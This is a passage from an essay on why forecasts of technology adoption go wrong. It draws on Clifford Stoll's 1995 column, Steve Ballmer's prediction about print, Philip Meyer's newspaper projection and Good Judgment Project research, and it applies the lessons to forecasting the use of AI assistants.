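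People also don't know that they make this mistake. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that laboratory participants were overconfident in their answers to questions involving exponential growth and in their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff argue that this overconfidence is why people seek too little help.

Exponential growth bias can make forecasts of a new service's early years too low, but it can't explain forecasts that are too high. It also matters less once growth slows. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that real growth usually reaches a limit, so a logistic curve may fit the long run better. Weekly use of AI assistants in the six countries the Reuters Institute surveys is already growing almost linearly.

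### Judging the new medium by the old one's job

On 27 February 1995 Newsweek published a column by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" (The 1995 Blog, *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago*, 2015). Stoll wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. The full text, in The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, gives his reasons. When he searched the web for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he spent 15 minutes sorting through hundreds of useless files. He also found reading a book on a disc unpleasant, and noted that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet.

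These were fair descriptions of the internet in 1995, but Stoll was wrong to treat them as permanent. He compared an early version of the new medium with the finished version of the old one, and judged the new one by how well it did the old one's job. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (The 1995 Blog, 2018) quotes a clearer example from his 1995 book, in which he preferred fax to e-mail because fax machines were everywhere. That advantage was bound to disappear as more people got e-mail.

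Stoll was less wrong about the next few years. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995, five months after the column, but online sales were still only about 0.6% of all US retail sales in the last quarter of 1999, according to the Census Bureau's first estimate. Stoll underestimated the later change, but the visionaries he was arguing with had expected too much too soon.

Expecting a new technology to do the same job as the old one can also make a forecast too high. The companies behind Viewtron assumed that households would want a screen for reading the newspaper, while Minitel's early users spent most of their time in chat rooms. Someone who forecasts assistants only as better search engines may miss what people end up doing with them. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often forecasters make this mistake.

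### First tries and keen users

Another cause is mistaking first use for regular use. Suppose a tenth of the population tries a service for the first time each year, and 60% of them soon give it up. After four years, 40% of people have tried it and 16% use it. A forecaster who extrapolates from the number who have tried it would expect 60% of people to be users by the sixth year, but the true figure would be 24%.

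The free trial of Times Mirror's Gateway service was misleading because many people who try a service don't go on to use it regularly. NORC's figures on occasional use of AI show that this gap is still wide.

People who forecast technology tend to be its heaviest users, and people judge others by themselves. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around a campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only 33% would. A forecaster who asks an assistant 20 questions a day could similarly overestimate other people's interest in using one.

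In 2008 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, told the Washington Post that within ten years there would be "no newspapers, no magazines that are delivered in paper form" (*Microsoft’s Steve Ballmer unplugged*, Whoriskey, 2008). He allowed that it might take eight years or 14. He based this on his own family's habits: his son stayed up all night playing Xbox games online with friends around the world, and he himself watched his favourite television programme on the internet.

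In 2018, ten years after the interview, American daily newspapers had a weekday circulation of 28.6 million, print and digital combined, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet*. By 2022, his latest date, Pew's figure was 20.9 million. Because these totals include digital circulation, they don't show how many people still read on paper. In August 2025, 17 years after the interview, 25% of American adults got news from printed newspapers or magazines at least sometimes, according to a survey in Pew's *News consumption across all platforms*.

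Ballmer was right about the direction, since 86% of adults in the same survey got news from digital devices at least sometimes. But he assumed that because online delivery suited him and his son better, everyone would give up print. His forecast, based on one enthusiastic family, left out readers who like paper or have never changed their routine.

Ballmer repeated the forecast in June 2009, when Patricia Sellers of Fortune interviewed him at an advertising festival in Cannes. Sellers (2009), in *Power Point*, didn't get the chance to ask whether he meant that paper editions would vanish. Seattle Weekly printed his words with "only traditional" inserted before "newspapers", which changes the forecast from print disappearing to print existing alongside other formats. The 2008 interview leaves no doubt about what he meant.

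### Dates that suit the forecaster

Ballmer also had a commercial reason to predict a quick end to print. Microsoft was competing with Google for online advertising and had recently tried to buy Yahoo. Advertisers who believed that print had ten years left would move their money online sooner.

Companies with an established product benefit from forecasts that put its replacement far in the future. In *A Bright Future for Newspapers*, Farhi (2005), a Washington Post reporter, made the case for print. He pointed to newspapers' local monopolies, large reporting staffs and profits of about 23 cents on every dollar of revenue. Only 2% of Americans relied on the internet as their one regular news source. All of this was accurate, but it described how strong newspapers were in 2005 and didn't show which way they were heading.

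Interests don't always follow this pattern. Stoll had no newspaper to protect, but his sceptical book went on sale within days of the column, according to The 1995 Blog. A forecaster's interests are also a poor guide to who will be wrong. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies, who gain most from excitement about AI, made smaller errors than superforecasters, who had nothing to sell.

### Visible arrivals and quiet departures

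A new service makes news when it reaches 100 million users, but people give up an old medium one at a time, often without noticing. Observers can therefore mistake rapid growth for a sign that the old medium is about to collapse, or a large remaining audience for a sign that it is safe.

Newspapers show how slowly people can abandon an older source of information. *Is Voting for Young People?* reports that in the 2016 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 3% of people under 25 read a newspaper every day, compared with 40% of senior citizens. With a gap that wide, readership could fall for decades as younger generations replace older ones, even if no individual changed their habits.

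Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, extended this survey's daily readership in a straight line for his 2004 book *The Vanishing Newspaper*. CounterPunch's *The Future of the Daily Press* (2005) quotes the book's projection that newspapers would run out of daily readers "late in the first quarter of 2043". The date became famous as the time when the last newspaper would close.

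The table compares the survey with a straight line from 69% in 1972 to zero in April 2043, the date Meyer later gave. The survey figures come from Demo Memo (2022), except the 2016 figure, which comes from its *Everyday Newspaper Readers Are Disappearing* (2019).

| Year | Read a newspaper every day | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 69% | 69% |
| 1982 | 52% | 59% |
| 1991 | 52% | 51% |
| 2002 | 42% | 40% |
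| 2012 | 27% | 30% |
| 2016 | 20% | 26% |
| 2021 | 21% | 21% |

The last three rows test the line, because those surveys came after the book. The line was up to six points too high and then exactly right, which is better than most 17-year forecasts do. This was partly luck, because readership fell faster than the line until 2016 and then stopped falling. Levine also puts it at around 20% since then. The pause may not last, because few young adults read a newspaper. The 2021 survey also moved from face-to-face interviews mainly to the web, which makes a small change hard to interpret.

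It was mostly others, rather than Meyer, who mistook the point where his trend line reached zero for the end of newspapers. Meyer (2008), in *The Elite Newspaper of the Future*, complained that The Economist had read his book this way. He expected publishers to stop printing long before the last reader gave up, and he warned that straight-line trends don't continue indefinitely. He told Farhi that he used the date, which Farhi gives as October 2044, as "an attention-getting device". The exact month was never meaningful, since versions of the same projection differ by more than a year.

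Meyer admitted an error that matters more for publishers facing AI. He had underestimated how fast the internet would damage newspapers, because much of the damage came through advertising. Classified advertisements grew from 18% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 1950 to 40% in 2000, but his book did not mention Craig Newmark, whose website Craigslist ran most such advertisements for free. Even an accurate forecast of readership can therefore miss when the business will fail.

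### Why famous failures prove little

Stoll's and Ballmer's predictions are famous because they were wrong, so cases like these can't show that people in general misjudge the pace of change.

Suppose 1,000 people make forecasts with no overall bias, so that 100 are far too low, 100 are far too high and the rest are about right. Writers are more likely to remember the low ones, because a dismissal of something everyone now uses is funny, while an overestimate of a forgotten product needs explaining. If they remember one in five of the low forecasts and one in 20 of the high ones, their collection will contain 20 low forecasts and five high ones, which will look like strong evidence that people underestimate new technology.

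Amara's law has a selection problem. People usually apply it to technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, and leave out failures such as videotex. For the successes, the long-run effect was nearly always larger than most people had expected.

People also misremember the forecasts themselves. Boing Boing (2010) mocked Stoll's column by paraphrasing it as claiming that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s". The Hustle later printed the paraphrase as Stoll's own words, above a reprint of the column, which doesn't contain them. It also wrongly told readers that he had predicted the internet would die after 1996.

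According to *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people remember recent events better than distant ones, which would be enough by itself to explain why lists of historical milestones become more crowded towards the present. This crowding looks like accelerating change.

A pattern that appeared in a small set of AI forecasts was absent from a larger one. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds onto computers. Each colleague's predicted date fell at about the time they would turn 70, just soon enough for them to benefit. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 dated predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012) and found no such pattern.

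A fair test of whether contemporaries misjudge the pace of change would need:

- every forecast from a defined source and period, collected without regard to how it turned out;
- technologies that failed as well as those that succeeded;
- a measurable quantity and date for each forecast, in its original wording;
- the direction of each error as well as its size;
- short and long horizons from the same forecasters.

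Albright's study meets the first two conditions because Kahn and Wiener drew up their list in 1967. But most items on the list gave no quantity, so they could not turn out too high or too low.

### Corrections that have worked

The best tests of how to improve judgement come from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. Among other things, the training taught them to start from a reference class of comparable past cases. People who mentioned such cases in their explanations also tended to be more accurate, though this may be because careful forecasters are both more accurate and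 more likely to mention them.

Scored track records help more. The project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into teams each year. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), these superforecasters had outperformed the others by more than 60% by the end of the tournament, and about 70% of them kept their place from year to year. Skill therefore lasts, although some of each year's best had been lucky. The superforecasters' record on AI suggests that this skill may not carry over to every subject.

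Combining forecasts is cheaper, because nobody has to work out who is best. J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 30 comparisons in *Combining Forecasts* (2001) and found that a simple average had errors 12.5% smaller than the typical forecast in it, with a range from 3% to 24%. The gain depends on how far forecasters make the same mistakes. If each of n forecasts has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

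σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error by 68% if the forecasters' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the typical error by only 9%, and adding more forecasters hardly helps. If all the forecasters expect AI progress to slow down and it doesn't, their average will be wrong in the same direction as each of them.

The way a forecaster presents figures seems to affect exponential growth bias more than the number of figures does. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when told how long cases took to double than when told the daily growth rate.

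The project's volunteers mostly answered questions whose answers would be known within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell close to chance for forecasts five years ahead. These corrections should therefore help with forecasts of how many people will use an assistant in 2027. There is much less reason to expect the same gains in forecasting when most people will call one their main source of information.
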